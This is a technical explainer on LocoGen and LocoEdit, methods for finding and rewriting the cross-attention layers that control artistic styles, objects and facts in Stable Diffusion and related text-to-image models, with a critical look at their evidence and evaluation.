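# LocoGen and LocoEdit: finding and editing the layers that control styles, objects and facts in text-to-image models

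## How a prompt shapes an image, and what earlier tracing found

LocoGen and LocoEdit are methods for changing how a text-to-image model depicts one style, object or fact without retraining it. The need usually arises after release, when, for example, an artist objects that the model imitates her paintings, a company wants its trademarked character removed from the output, or the model still shows a country's former head of state. Retraining on cleaned or updated data would solve these problems, but such models learn from billions of captioned images, so their owners would much rather change a small part of the finished network.

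LocoGen finds the few adjacent layers through which the prompt controls a given attribute. LocoEdit then uses a formula to compute new weights for those layers. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues presented both methods at the machine learning conference ICML, in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024). They tested the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL and on OpenJourney, an offshoot of Stable Diffusion. Several of them had published an earlier study of where such models hold visual knowledge, and they developed LocoGen because of that study's limits.

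### Denoising and cross-attention

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise. During training, its developers add varying amounts of random noise to real images, and a network learns to predict that noise. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and applies the network for a fixed number of steps, removing some of the predicted noise each time. Stable Diffusion, the open model family that most of this research uses, works on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced that design. Its denoising network is a UNet, in which a down-block shrinks the image representation, a mid-block processes it at its smallest, and an up-block enlarges it again.

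A separate network, the text encoder, turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors, one per token (a word or part of a word). This sequence is called the text embedding. In Stable Diffusion, the encoder comes from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images to match pictures with descriptions. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) lists the encoder at 123 million parameters and the UNet at about 860 million.

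The UNet reads the text embedding in its cross-attention layers. Layer number $i$ computes

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

$$Q=W_Q^{(i)}\,\varphi_i(z_t),\qquad K=W_K^{(i)}\,c,\qquad V=W_V^{(i)}\,c.$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy image at step $t$, $\varphi_i(z_t)$ is the image representation at that layer, with one vector per location, and $c$ is the text embedding. The queries $Q$ come from the image, and the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the text. For each location, the layer compares the query with every token's key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector, keeps these comparisons from growing too large. The softmax turns them into weights that add up to one, and the location receives the weighted average of the tokens' values. The key matrix $W_K$ therefore helps determine which locations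 respond to a token, and the value matrix $W_V$ determines what the token contributes to them.

The text encoder runs once, before denoising begins, and every cross-attention layer receives the same text embedding $c$ at every step. The keys and values in a given layer therefore depend only on the prompt and that layer's own two matrices. An experimenter can give one layer a different prompt while the others keep the original, as LocoGen does, or work out in advance how new matrices will transform a given phrase, as LocoEdit requires. Newer models with joint attention do not keep the text embedding fixed, because they update the text representation along with the image.

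### CLIP-Score

Nobody wants to judge thousands of generated images by eye, so researchers in this area lean on an automatic measure, CLIP-Score. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, devised it for grading image captions. CLIP converts the image into a vector $v$ and the text into a vector $u$, and the score is

$$2.5\cdot\max(\cos(u,v),\,0),$$

where the cosine is higher the more closely the two vectors point in the same direction. The factor of 2.5 is there because raw cosines in practice run only from about 0 to 0.4. The values in the diffusion papers mostly lie between 0.2 and 0.3, which suggests that their authors left the factor out. On that narrow scale a shift of 0.05 is not a small one.

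Hessel and colleagues found that the score agreed with human ratings better than earlier measures did when captions literally described the picture. It did less well on news captions, which require background knowledge. This is some reason for caution with prompts such as "the President of the United States", where the score is limited by how well CLIP associates the office with a face.

### Causal tracing, from GPT to Stable Diffusion

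The earlier study borrowed its method from research on language models. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the parts of a GPT model that produce a fact such as the location of the Space Needle. They ran the model three times. In the clean run, it completed a sentence about the Space Needle with "Seattle". In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually spoiled the answer. In the third run, they kept the noise but restored a single internal activation from the clean run, then measured how much the probability of "Seattle" recovered. The gain over the corrupted run is that activation's indirect effect. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, strong effects appeared in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. The MLPs there (the feedforward part of each layer) had a peak effect of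 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, carried this procedure over to Stable Diffusion 1.4. (The 2024 paper gives the version as 1.5, which has the same architecture.) Their clean model generates an image from a prompt such as "airplane in the style of Van Gogh". In the corrupted model, Gaussian noise covers the word embedding of "Van Gogh", and the image loses the style. The restored model is the corrupted one with the activations of a single layer copied over from the clean model; for a UNet layer, they repeat the copying at every denoising step. An image has no single probability to compare, so they measured the indirect effect of a layer $a$ as a difference in CLIP-Score:

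$$\text{CLIPScore}(x^{\text{restored}}_{a},\,p)-\text{CLIPScore}(x^{\text{corrupted}},\,p),$$

with $p$ the original prompt and $x$ the generated image. The second term is the same whichever layer they restore, so the first is enough to rank the layers.

The researchers traced all 70 layers of the UNet, including 16 cross-attention layers, and the 24 layers of the text encoder. The test captions covered objects (168 captions), styles (560), colors (560) and actions (56). They excluded captions about viewpoint and count because Stable Diffusion often gets those wrong even without corruption.

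Faithful and unfaithful images had similar CLIP-Scores, so Basu and colleagues used human ratings to help decide which layers counted as causal. They had people rate images for ten prompts per attribute and kept the layers that restored the attribute for all ten. The lowest average CLIP-Score among those layers became the cut-off for the full set of captions. Because the cut-off rests on a small sample, a layer close to it could have been classified either way.

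In the UNet, causal layers were spread throughout the network, more densely in the up-block, and each attribute had its own set. Restoring the first self-attention layer, where image locations read from one another, brought back a style but not an object, an action or a color. Restoring a residual block in the down-block brought back objects, and restoring a feedforward layer there brought back colors. Although the UNet reads the prompt through its cross-attention layers, restoring them brought back nothing, except that the one in the mid-block brought back actions. This surprised the authors, and it matters for LocoGen because LocoGen searches those same cross-attention layers.

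In another experiment, they replaced the whole text embedding with noise in every cross-attention layer after the restored one. The right object still appeared when they restored the residual block that is causal for objects. This is probably because the clean activations at that point already contain what earlier layers and earlier denoising steps took from the prompt, so later layers don't need the prompt. A high indirect effect shows that a layer's activations carry an attribute, but not that the layer's weights store it or that the prompt influences the image there.

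Tracing gave a much simpler result in the text encoder, which had only one causal state for all four attributes: the output of the first self-attention layer at the last subject token, such as the last token of "Van Gogh". Restoring other layers did not produce faithful images. The position makes some sense, because each token in CLIP's encoder attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last token of a name is the first that can combine information from the whole name. It is less clear why restoring later layers at the same token fails, and Basu and colleagues do not explain it. They note that in GPT models, by contrast, the decisive components are MLPs in the middle of the network.

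### DiffQuickFix

A single causal state is a convenient target. DiffQuickFix, the editing method in the same paper, changes one weight matrix, the output matrix of the text encoder's first self-attention layer. Given an original phrase and a target phrase, say "Van Gogh" and "Painting", it looks for the matrix that gives the last subject token of the original the output that the target used to produce, with a penalty for straying from the old weights. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, so the edit needs no training images and takes about a second, against six minutes or more for the two fine-tuning methods that Basu and colleagues used for comparison. (They advertise a 1000-fold speed-up; those timings imply something closer to 400.)

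The edit also checked the tracing. Editing the first self-attention layer lowered the CLIP-Score for the unwanted concept, while the same edit in any of the eleven later layers changed the images little. Updating the US president from Donald Trump to Joe Biden lowered the score for the outdated answer from 0.28 to 0.23 and raised the score for the new one from 0.22 to 0.29. Removing 50 artists at once lowered the average score for their names from 0.29 to 0.21.

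The edit leaves the UNet unchanged, however. After the edit removed "Van Gogh", the prompt "Starry night painting" still got around it because the prompt shares no token with the artist's name. Basu and colleagues concede that an attacker could potentially recover a concept in the same way by optimizing the prompt.

### The same tracing on newer models

These findings all come from early Stable Diffusion. The 2024 paper first repeats the tracing on three newer models: Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion XL (SD-XL) and DeepFloyd, another openly released diffusion model.

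Stable Diffusion 2.1 has a larger CLIP encoder than its predecessors, but its single causal state is in the same layer and at the same token. An appendix to the 2023 paper had already reported this, along with early evidence that DiffQuickFix works on that model. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues found no such state in SD-XL or DeepFloyd.

SD-XL runs two CLIP-type encoders on the prompt and joins their outputs, so each token's vector has 2,048 entries instead of the 768 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023, *SDXL*). The second encoder also produces a single vector summarizing the prompt, which reaches the UNet without going through the cross-attention layers. DeepFloyd uses T5, a language model trained only on text.

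The UNets changed as well. In SD-XL, only about 5% of the UNet layers are causal, or roughly 11 of the 227 reported on the conference poster. In DeepFloyd's UNet, no layer has a strong causal effect.

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues infer that the single state in the text encoder arises only when a CLIP encoder is used by itself. This fits all four models, but that is a small sample, and the models differ in more than their encoders. SD-XL, for example, also has a UNet three times the size of its predecessors'. DiffQuickFix works by rewriting that single state, so it can't be used on SD-XL or DeepFloyd, which have no such state.

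## Finding the layers that control an attribute: LocoGen

Causal tracing, which damages the prompt and then repairs one layer, had found no single state to edit in SD-XL or DeepFloyd, so the researchers developed LocoGen. It gives a few cross-attention layers a different prompt and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. If Van Gogh's style disappears when only two layers receive "a painting", those two layers control the style. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* calls them controlling layers.

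### The procedure

The experimenter first writes pairs of prompts, each with an original prompt that contains the attribute and a target prompt that removes or updates it. For objects, Snoopy becomes a dog, Nemo a fish and R2-D2 a robot. For facts, the target is the answer the researchers wanted the model to give: "Joe Biden" for the president of the United States and "Prince Charles" for the British monarch. For styles, the target is "a painting".

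The search then runs as follows, for a model with $M$ cross-attention layers and a window of $m$ adjacent ones:

1. Encode the original prompt as $c$ and the target prompt as $c'$.
2. Start from the same noise that produced the original image. At every denoising step, give $c'$ to the layers in the window and $c$ to all the others.
3. Measure the CLIP-Score of the finished image.
4. Do the same for all $N$ prompt pairs and average the scores.
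5. Move the window along by one layer and repeat, until it has covered every position.

Step 2 has one complication. Stable Diffusion makes two noise predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference between them so that the image follows the prompt more closely. This technique is called classifier-free guidance. LocoGen changes only the prediction that uses the prompt:

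$$\hat{\epsilon}=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,c',t)+\alpha\left(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,c',t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\right),$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the UNet's noise prediction and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the guidance. The researchers used DDIM, a sampling method that in its standard form adds no new randomness along the way. With the same starting noise, any difference between the two images therefore comes from the text in the window.

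Let $x_{i,j}$ be the image for prompt pair $i$ when the window starts at layer $j$, with $T_i$ the original prompt and $T'_i$ the target. For styles and objects, the best window is the one whose images match the original prompt least:

$$j^*=\arg\min_j\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{CLIPScore}(x_{i,j},\,T_i).$$

For facts, it is the one whose images match the target prompt most:

$$j^*=\arg\max_j\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{CLIPScore}(x_{i,j},\,T'_i).$$

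Basu, Rezaei and colleagues do not explain the difference. A plausible explanation is that a portrait of Charles is still a portrait of the British monarch, so a correct update need not lower the score with the original prompt.

The rule for styles and objects is the weaker one, because an image can match the original prompt poorly for the wrong reason. If a swap removes the house along with Van Gogh's brushwork, the score for "A house in the style of Van Gogh" falls further than if the house had stayed. The researchers describe the target prompt in two ways. In the main text, it keeps the object and replaces only the artist. In the appendix, it is "a painting", which also removes the house from the window's text. The published examples mostly still show the original scene, but the score does not ensure this.

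### Choosing the window size

To find the smallest window that works, the researchers set a threshold for the average CLIP-Score, start with $m=1$, and enlarge the window until the best position meets the threshold. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the score levels off after $m=2$, so a third layer adds little.

Some window will pass any reasonable threshold, because at $m=M$ every layer receives the target prompt and the model generates the target image. The interesting result is that so few layers are enough, though the exact number depends partly on the threshold the researchers chose.

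Restricting the search to adjacent layers greatly reduces the number of candidates. With 16 cross-attention layers and $m=2$, there are 15 windows, compared with 120 possible pairs. With the 70 layers of SD-XL and $m=3$, there are 68 windows, compared with 54,740 possible triples. At $m=5$, there are 66 windows and about 12 million possible combinations. Since each candidate requires a full set of $N$ images, an exhaustive search of SD-XL is infeasible.

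LocoGen can't find the layers that control an attribute if those layers are far apart, and there is evidence that some attributes are controlled this way. In *P+*, published a year before LocoGen, Voynov, Chu and colleagues (2023) gave different prompts to different layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4. In their opening demonstration, they split the cross-attention layers into coarse ones, which work on a small, low-resolution version of the image, and fine ones, which work at higher resolution. When the coarse layers were given "green lizard" and the fine layers "red cube", the model generated a red lizard.

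They followed this with a larger test on 64 random pairs of prompts, each naming a color, an object and a style. Starting from the middle of the UNet and working outward, they switched more and more layers from the first prompt to the second. The object changed once the coarse layers had switched, but the color did not fully change until nearly all the layers had. The UNet's fine layers lie at both ends of the network, with the coarse ones in between, so no small window of adjacent layers can cover both ends. The LocoGen experiments covered styles, objects and facts but not colors, so they did not run into this case.

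Voynov and colleagues concluded that every layer contributes something to style, while LocoGen traces an artist's style to two layers out of 16. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the tests had different criteria. LocoGen's test requires the images to stop resembling the named artist's work, while the one in *P+* requires one style to replace another, such as graffiti replacing impressionism. Removing the artist's name from two layers may well be enough to lose a recognizable Van Gogh even if other layers also affect how the picture looks.

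LocoGen could also miss controlling layers that are redundant. If two distant layers can each produce a style on their own, intervening on a window that covers only one of them will change nothing, and LocoGen won't identify either.

### The locations

The search gave the following starting layers. DeepFloyd is not in the table because its locations change from prompt to prompt.

| Model | Cross-attention layers | Style | Objects | Facts | Window size $m$ |
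|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| OpenJourney | 16 | 8 | 6 | 6 | not given separately |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| SD-XL | 70 | 45 | 15 | 45 | style 3, objects 5, facts 3 or 5 |

Some entries in the last column are uncertain because the paper is inconsistent. For style in Stable Diffusion 2.1, the value is $m=2$ in the text, but a figure caption lists $m=3$ for the whole model. For facts in SD-XL, it is $m=3$ in the text and $m=5$ in the caption. The layers are a small share of the model either way, since even five are only 7% of SD-XL's total, but anyone reproducing the results has to guess which value to use.

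A bigger problem is that the layer numbers are ambiguous. An appendix gives each cross-attention layer in SD-XL one number, from 0 to 69, but for the three smaller models it numbers the key and value matrices separately, from 0 to 31. "Layer 8" in Stable Diffusion 1.5 could therefore mean the ninth cross-attention layer, which is in the up-block, or the key matrix of the fifth, which is in the down-block.

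The evidence is mixed on whether the numbers refer to matrices. If they do, $m=2$ starting at 6 or 8 covers the key and value matrices of exactly one layer, which would fit the appendix captions, where the researchers write of a "unique layer" for each attribute. But a window starting at 7, as for facts in Stable Diffusion 2.1, would then cover one layer's value matrix and the next layer's key matrix, which would be a strange choice. Counting matrices would also change the size of the search, to 31 windows compared with 496 pairs.

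### Other evidence on SD-XL

SD-XL's layer numbering is clear enough to compare with other work. Layer 45 and the few layers after it are all in the block named `up_blocks.0.attentions.1` in the model's code. Layer 15 and the few after it are in `down_blocks.2.attentions.1`.

In *InstantStyle*, Wang, Spinelli and colleagues (2024) found the same two blocks with a different method. They wanted SD-XL to copy the style of a reference picture without copying its contents, and they used IP-Adapter, an add-on that feeds the picture's features into the cross-attention layers alongside the text. They compared the effects of the model's 11 attention blocks and found that `up_blocks.0.attentions.1` captured style (color, material and atmosphere) and `down_blocks.2.attentions.1` captured spatial layout.

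The agreement on style is encouraging because the two groups changed different inputs and had different aims. The evidence isn't overwhelming, though, because the block holds 10 of the 70 layers, so a layer picked at random would be in it one time in seven. The match for objects is looser, since the layout of a scene is different from whether it contains a particular object, such as Snoopy.

A single number probably makes the boundaries of these blocks look sharper than they are. *One-Shot Learning for Pose-Guided Person Image Synthesis in the Wild* (2024) reports that the neighboring block, `up_blocks.0.attentions.0`, also contributes to style. LocoGen would miss a weaker contribution like this because it returns only the best window.

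"Objects" may also be too broad a category. Hu (2026), in *Abstract-LoRA*, repeated the prompt swap on SD-XL with whole blocks instead of small windows. When one block received a prompt about a man taking a selfie and the others received the same prompt about a woman, the person changed but the background stayed the same. To change a plain background into a complex one, Hu had to swap the prompt in a different block.

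Hu then used the background block in a style-transfer method that trains small add-on weights for selected blocks. In scenes with complex architecture, adding the block raised similarity to the content image from 0.389 to 0.543 but lowered similarity to the style image from 0.919 to 0.872. Training any extra block might have helped, so the swap is clearer evidence. LocoGen's object prompts replace one character or animal with another, so the layers found with them may control the subject of a picture and have little effect on its surroundings.

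### Does the architecture determine the location?

OpenJourney has the same controlling layers as Stable Diffusion 1.5, although its developers trained it further on images from Midjourney, a commercial image generator. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues take this as a sign that the layers' locations depend more on a model's architecture than on its training data.

That conclusion is hard to draw from this pair. OpenJourney is a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, so it began with that model's weights as well as its architecture. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only a little, so the inherited weights explain the match equally well.

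Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 make a better comparison because they have similar UNets but were trained separately. Objects are at 6 in version 1.5 and 8 in version 2.1, facts are at 6 and 7, and style is at 8 in both. The researchers suggest that the different text encoders may be responsible for the changes, but ordinary variation between training runs could also explain them. Training one architecture twice, with the same text encoder but different random starting weights, would help to separate these explanations.

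### What human raters saw

The researchers chose the windows using CLIP-Score, so they also had people check whether the windows worked. Five raters each looked at 132 pairs of images, 33 from each of the four models in the table. Each pair had an original image and one made with the target prompt in the controlling layers, and the raters scored how much the attribute had changed on a scale of 1 to 5.

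The researchers report a success rate of 92.58%, which corresponds to 611 of the 660 ratings. But they count every rating above 1 as a success, including a 2. Counting only ratings of 4 or 5 gives a more mixed result:

| Attribute | Ratings of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|
| Style | 37.5% |
| Objects | 62.2% |
| Facts | 86.7% |

Some of this gap may arise because a change of head of state is easier to see than the loss of Van Gogh's style from a painting. Even so, fewer than two in five style ratings indicate a clear change, and removing an artist's style is one of the main uses the researchers propose.

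The raters saw no images from other windows, so their answers can't show that the chosen layers work better than neighboring ones. The evidence for that is the CLIP-Score curves. The raters also were not asked whether the rest of the picture stayed intact.

### Direct and indirect effects

In causal tracing, restoring single cross-attention layers in early versions of Stable Diffusion recovered almost nothing, yet with LocoGen, changing the text input to a couple of these layers can remove a style. These results seem to conflict, but both can be right because the two experiments test different things.

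Tracing and LocoGen can give different results when two layers control a style. Suppose Van Gogh's style appears only if two cross-attention layers both receive his name. Tracing restores one layer while the other still receives a corrupted prompt, so the style doesn't return and neither layer looks important. LocoGen removes the name from one layer's input, and the style disappears. If either layer is instead enough on its own, tracing brings the style back through each of them, while LocoGen finds nothing unless its window covers both. The results for early Stable Diffusion look more like the first case, although the number of layers changed may also explain some of the difference, since tracing restored one at a time and LocoGen usually changes several.

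The researchers describe the difference as one between indirect and direct effects. These terms come from causal mediation analysis, a statistical framework for studying how a cause acts through intermediate variables, which Basu and colleagues adapted for their tracing. LocoGen's "direct effect" is how the image changes when a layer's text input changes.

"Direct" is a loose description of that quantity. In mediation analysis, a direct effect is normally the effect that remains when the intermediate variables are held fixed. LocoGen holds nothing fixed after the swap, so the score also includes the changes that the window's new output causes in every later layer and denoising step.

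For the same reason, a controlling layer may not be where the model stores its knowledge of an attribute. To paint like Van Gogh, a model needs something that recognizes his name and something that produces his brushwork. The first could be in the text encoder and the second in layers after the window. Replacing the name in the window would still remove the style, because it would block the signal between the two. DiffQuickFix removes the same style without changing the cross-attention layers, so being able to remove a style at some point in the network doesn't prove that the style is stored there.

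## Rewriting the layers: LocoEdit

LocoGen changes a picture by giving a few layers a different prompt, and someone would have to repeat that swap for every image. LocoEdit makes the change permanent. It computes new key and value matrices for the controlling layers, so that "Van Gogh" produces roughly the keys and values that "painting" used to produce. (Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing*, use the name LOCO Edit for a different method, which edits individual images and leaves the model's weights alone.)

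### The formula

LocoEdit needs the same kind of prompt pairs as LocoGen. From each prompt, the researchers keep only the embedding of the last subject token. They stack the vectors from the original prompts as the rows of a matrix $X$ and those from the target prompts as the rows of a second matrix $X_t$. Several prompts are useful because CLIP's vector for "Gogh" also depends on the words before it.

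Let $\hat W$ be a layer's old key matrix. The new matrix $W$ is the one that minimizes

$$\|XW-X_t\hat W\|^2+\lambda\,\|W-\hat W\|^2.$$

The embeddings are rows, so the weight matrix multiplies them on the right. The first term measures how far the new keys for the original phrases are from the old keys for the target phrases. If it reached zero, this layer would give "Van Gogh" exactly the key it previously gave "painting". The second term penalizes changes to the matrix, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

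The expression is quadratic in $W$, so its minimum is where the derivative is zero:

$$2X^T(XW-X_t\hat W)+2\lambda(W-\hat W)=0.$$

Moving everything that contains $W$ to the left gives $(X^TX+\lambda I)W=X^TX_t\hat W+\lambda\hat W$, and therefore

$$W=(X^TX+\lambda I)^{-1}(X^TX_t\hat W+\lambda\hat W).$$

The penalty also ensures that the inverse exists. The rank of $X^TX$ can't exceed the number of prompts, so $X^TX$ isn't invertible when there are fewer prompts than embedding entries (768 in Stable Diffusion 1.5). Adding $\lambda I$ makes it invertible for any positive $\lambda$.

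The same formula gives the new value matrix, and the researchers apply it separately to each controlling layer. They set $\lambda$ to 0.01 throughout. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* uses $Y_{\text{target}}$ where this section has $X_t\hat W$. The paper doesn't define $Y_{\text{target}}$, but $X_t\hat W$ is the only reading that fits its objective.

### A worked example

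Suppose embeddings have two entries, the layer outputs a single number, and there is one prompt pair. The original phrase is $x=(1,1)$, the target phrase is $x_t=(1,0)$, and the old matrix is $\hat W=(2,4)^T$. The old output is 6 for $x$ and 2 for $x_t$, so the edit should lower the output for $x$ to 2.

With a single pair, the formula simplifies to

$$W=\hat W+\frac{x^T(x_t\hat W-x\hat W)}{\|x\|^2+\lambda}.$$

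For $\lambda=0.01$, this subtracts $4/2.01\approx1.99$ from both entries of $\hat W$ and leaves about $(0.01,\,2.01)^T$. The table shows what happens to three inputs. Its last column shows the results with an added protection that LocoEdit doesn't have.

| Input | Old output | $\lambda=0.01$ | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=0.01$, with $x_t$ protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x=(1,1)$, goal 2 | 6 | 2.02 | 3.33 | 2.04 |
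| $x_t=(1,0)$ | 2 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 1.96 |
| $(1,-1)$ | −2 | −2 | −2 | 1.88 |

The edit almost reaches its goal for $x$, but it also badly distorts the output for $x_t$, which was not meant to change. The change in any other input's output is proportional to that input's dot product with $x$, which measures how much the two overlap. The input $(1,-1)$ has no overlap with $x$, so its output stays at −2, but the target phrase does overlap, so its output changes too. In a real model, removing Van Gogh could therefore change what the edited layers do with the word "painting" and with the names of other painters.

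Raising $\lambda$ to 1 weakens both the edit and the damage. The output for $x$ reaches only 3.33, leaving a third of the original gap to its goal, while the output for $x_t$ falls only to 0.67. For a single pair, the remaining share of the gap is $\lambda/(\|x\|^2+\lambda)$, so how much a given $\lambda$ weakens the edit depends on the length of the embedding.

The last column adds a second prompt pair, with $x_t$ as both original and target, to keep the output for $x_t$ unchanged. This works, but the output for $(1,-1)$ now goes from −2 to 1.88. With only two entries per embedding, the formula cannot make the edit, preserve the output for $x_t$, and leave all other outputs unchanged. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, which gives the formula much more freedom, but protecting one phrase can still shift some of the change onto unprotected phrases.

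### Earlier edits of the same layers

The objective comes from *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023), which used it to change the details a model fills in by default when a prompt doesn't specify them. The paper's method, TIME, can make roses blue by default by mapping "a pack of roses" to "a pack of blue roses". It matches each token of the first prompt with the same token in the second and drops the extra word "blue", because the text encoder has already carried its meaning into the later tokens. TIME edits the key and value matrices of all 16 cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion 1.4. These make up 2.2% of the diffusion model's parameters, and the edit takes about 0.4 seconds.

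LocoEdit changes only the layers that LocoGen finds, and it maps only the last subject token. Editing fewer layers should leave more of the model intact. Mapping only one token is riskier, because the tokens after an artist's name can also carry information about the artist. Those later tokens are not in $X$, so the edit affects them only as far as they overlap with the tokens in $X$.

TIME's experiments also help explain what $\lambda=0.01$ does in practice. On a validation set of eight edits, Orgad and colleagues measured how often an edit carried over to related prompts and how often it left neighboring prompts unchanged. In their main setup, raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 100,000 lowered the first rate from 67.8% to 33.1% and raised the second from 65.4% to 74.5%. Between 0.01 and 100, however, neither rate changed by more than about five percentage points. Real embeddings evidently have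 such large norms that a small $\lambda$ hardly restrains the edit. LocoEdit's value therefore probably does little except keep the matrix invertible, and it is barely large enough even for that, since Orgad and colleagues found their formula numerically unstable below 0.01.

The penalty is also indiscriminate. It discourages change in every direction equally, whether or not the direction corresponds to anything users care about. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced it with a list of concepts to protect. Their objective has one sum over the concepts $E$ to edit and another over the concepts $P$ to preserve:

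$$\sum_{i\in E}\|c_iW-c_i^*\hat W\|^2+\sum_{j\in P}\|c_jW-c_j\hat W\|^2,$$

where $c_i^*$ is the replacement for $c_i$. TIME is the special case in which $P$ contains only the coordinate axes of the embedding space, scaled according to $\lambda$.

LocoEdit has no such list. This could matter most when someone removes many artists at once. When Gandikota and colleagues erased 10 artists, they needed to protect about 500 others to keep interference with the remaining artists close to zero. The list may matter less for a single object. When they erased ten object classes one at a time, including churches, golf balls and French horns, without protecting anything, a classifier still recognized the other nine as often as before. But these classes have little in common, so the test is weak evidence about similar ones. LocoEdit users can protect concepts as in the worked example, by adding prompt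 pairs whose original and target are the same.

### Results

LocoEdit works on all four models for which LocoGen found stable locations. After editing, images made from prompts with the unwanted style or object have a lower CLIP-Score, and images of facts match the correct answer better. For styles, the score drops most on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and OpenJourney and less on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SD-XL. Facts update about equally well on all four.

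The weaker style edits may be due more to the layers than to the formula. Editing a few layers is unlikely to achieve more than giving those layers a different prompt. In the human study of LocoGen, which tested such prompt swaps, 62% of ratings for OpenJourney and 58% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 were 4 or 5, against 50% for SD-XL and 43% for Stable Diffusion 2.1. These figures combine styles, objects and facts, so the comparison is rough.

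The researchers compared LocoEdit on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DiffQuickFix, which edits the text encoder with a similar formula, and with two methods that fine-tune the model, Concept-Ablation and Concept-Deletion. LocoEdit is comparable to them on style and slightly worse on objects. It is better than DiffQuickFix on facts, which the fine-tuning methods don't update.

They explain the result on objects by saying that LocoEdit changes some of an object's characteristics and leaves the rest, which they consider enough to remove the trademarked features. An edited Snoopy would then still be a cartoon dog, but less recognizable as Snoopy. That may be what a trademark owner wants, but CLIP-Score isn't enough to confirm it, because a moderate drop could equally mean that the character is still there and badly drawn.

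To test whether the edits harm ordinary use, the researchers generated images for 320 generic prompts, which placed each of 80 everyday objects in four locations. The scores below are on a scale 100 times that of the earlier ones.

| Model | After a style edit | After an object edit |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 30.04 | 30.04 |
| DiffQuickFix | 29.61 | 29.32 |
| LocoEdit | 29.99 | 29.40 |

LocoEdit's style edit does almost no harm. The object edit does more harm with both methods, and LocoEdit's advantage over DiffQuickFix there is only 0.08, which could easily be noise. The dot products in the worked example suggest why the object edit does more harm. The test prompts name objects, so their embeddings probably overlap more with the name of an object than with the name of an artist.

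If editing every cross-attention layer worked just as well, there would be no need for LocoGen to search for the right ones. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues conclude that the localized edit is better, but they report no scores for the full edit, only sample images in which it gives wrong results for some objects and facts. They also leave TIME and Unified Concept Editing, the two methods closest to LocoEdit, out of their baselines. Changing fewer layers plausibly does less damage, but the experiments do not establish how much it helps.

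### Switching off single neurons

The researchers also tried a more selective way to remove a style from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each entry in a layer's key or value vector counts as a neuron, and the method switches off those that respond most to the artist's name:

1. Write a set of prompts that name the artist, and a second set without any artist.
2. Compute the keys and values for the last subject token of every prompt.
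3. For each neuron, calculate a z-score, which measures how strongly its activations differ between the two sets.
4. Rank the neurons by the size of this score, ignoring its sign, and switch off the top ones while the model generates images.

They switched off 30, 50 or 100 of the 1,280 neurons in the controlling layers and tested the effect on six artists' styles, including those of Van Gogh, Monet and the contemporary illustrator Greg Rutkowski. The images matched the phrase "style of" plus the artist's name less well, and the style faded further as they switched off more neurons. Image quality also fell, probably because the same neurons carry information about other attributes. Leaving a neuron off affects every prompt, including those that don't mention the artist.

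The result is suggestive, but the test was easy. The researchers chose the neurons using the same scene descriptions with which they later tested the effect, so it is unclear how well the choice carries over to new prompts. They also did not switch off 100 random neurons for comparison, so part of the drop in CLIP-Score could come from general damage to the image.

### How to check an edit

A successful edit must lower the score for the target, but breaking the model also lowers it. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports that on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a method called SAeUron erased its target concepts in 100% of tests, while the average CLIP-Score for general image generation fell from 25.75 to 14.07. LocoEdit passes the test for this kind of failure, which uses the 320 generic prompts.

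Edits also need to be tested on prompts about neighboring concepts, because an edit can harm these without affecting much else. Teaching the model that dogs are green, for instance, should not produce green cats. When Orgad and colleagues tested TIME on 104 edits, the CLIP-Score on ordinary captions fell only from 31.24 to 30.88, but the share of neighboring prompts that still gave the right image fell from 90% to 68%. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) finds that most benchmarks still put little emphasis on similar but distinct concepts.

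Two benchmarks from 2025 do test them. Neither includes LocoEdit, but both include Unified Concept Editing, which makes the same kind of change in more layers. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) used 5,056 prompts that combine objects with sizes, colors and materials. After an edit with Unified Concept Editing, the model produced the right image for 67% of the concepts it should have kept, down from 92%. Across the six methods tested, the harm was greatest for concepts whose CLIP embeddings were most similar to that of the erased concept, as expected from the worked example. Attributes also moved to other objects. For example, after a method erased "couch", the "blue" of a blue couch could end up on a potted plant.

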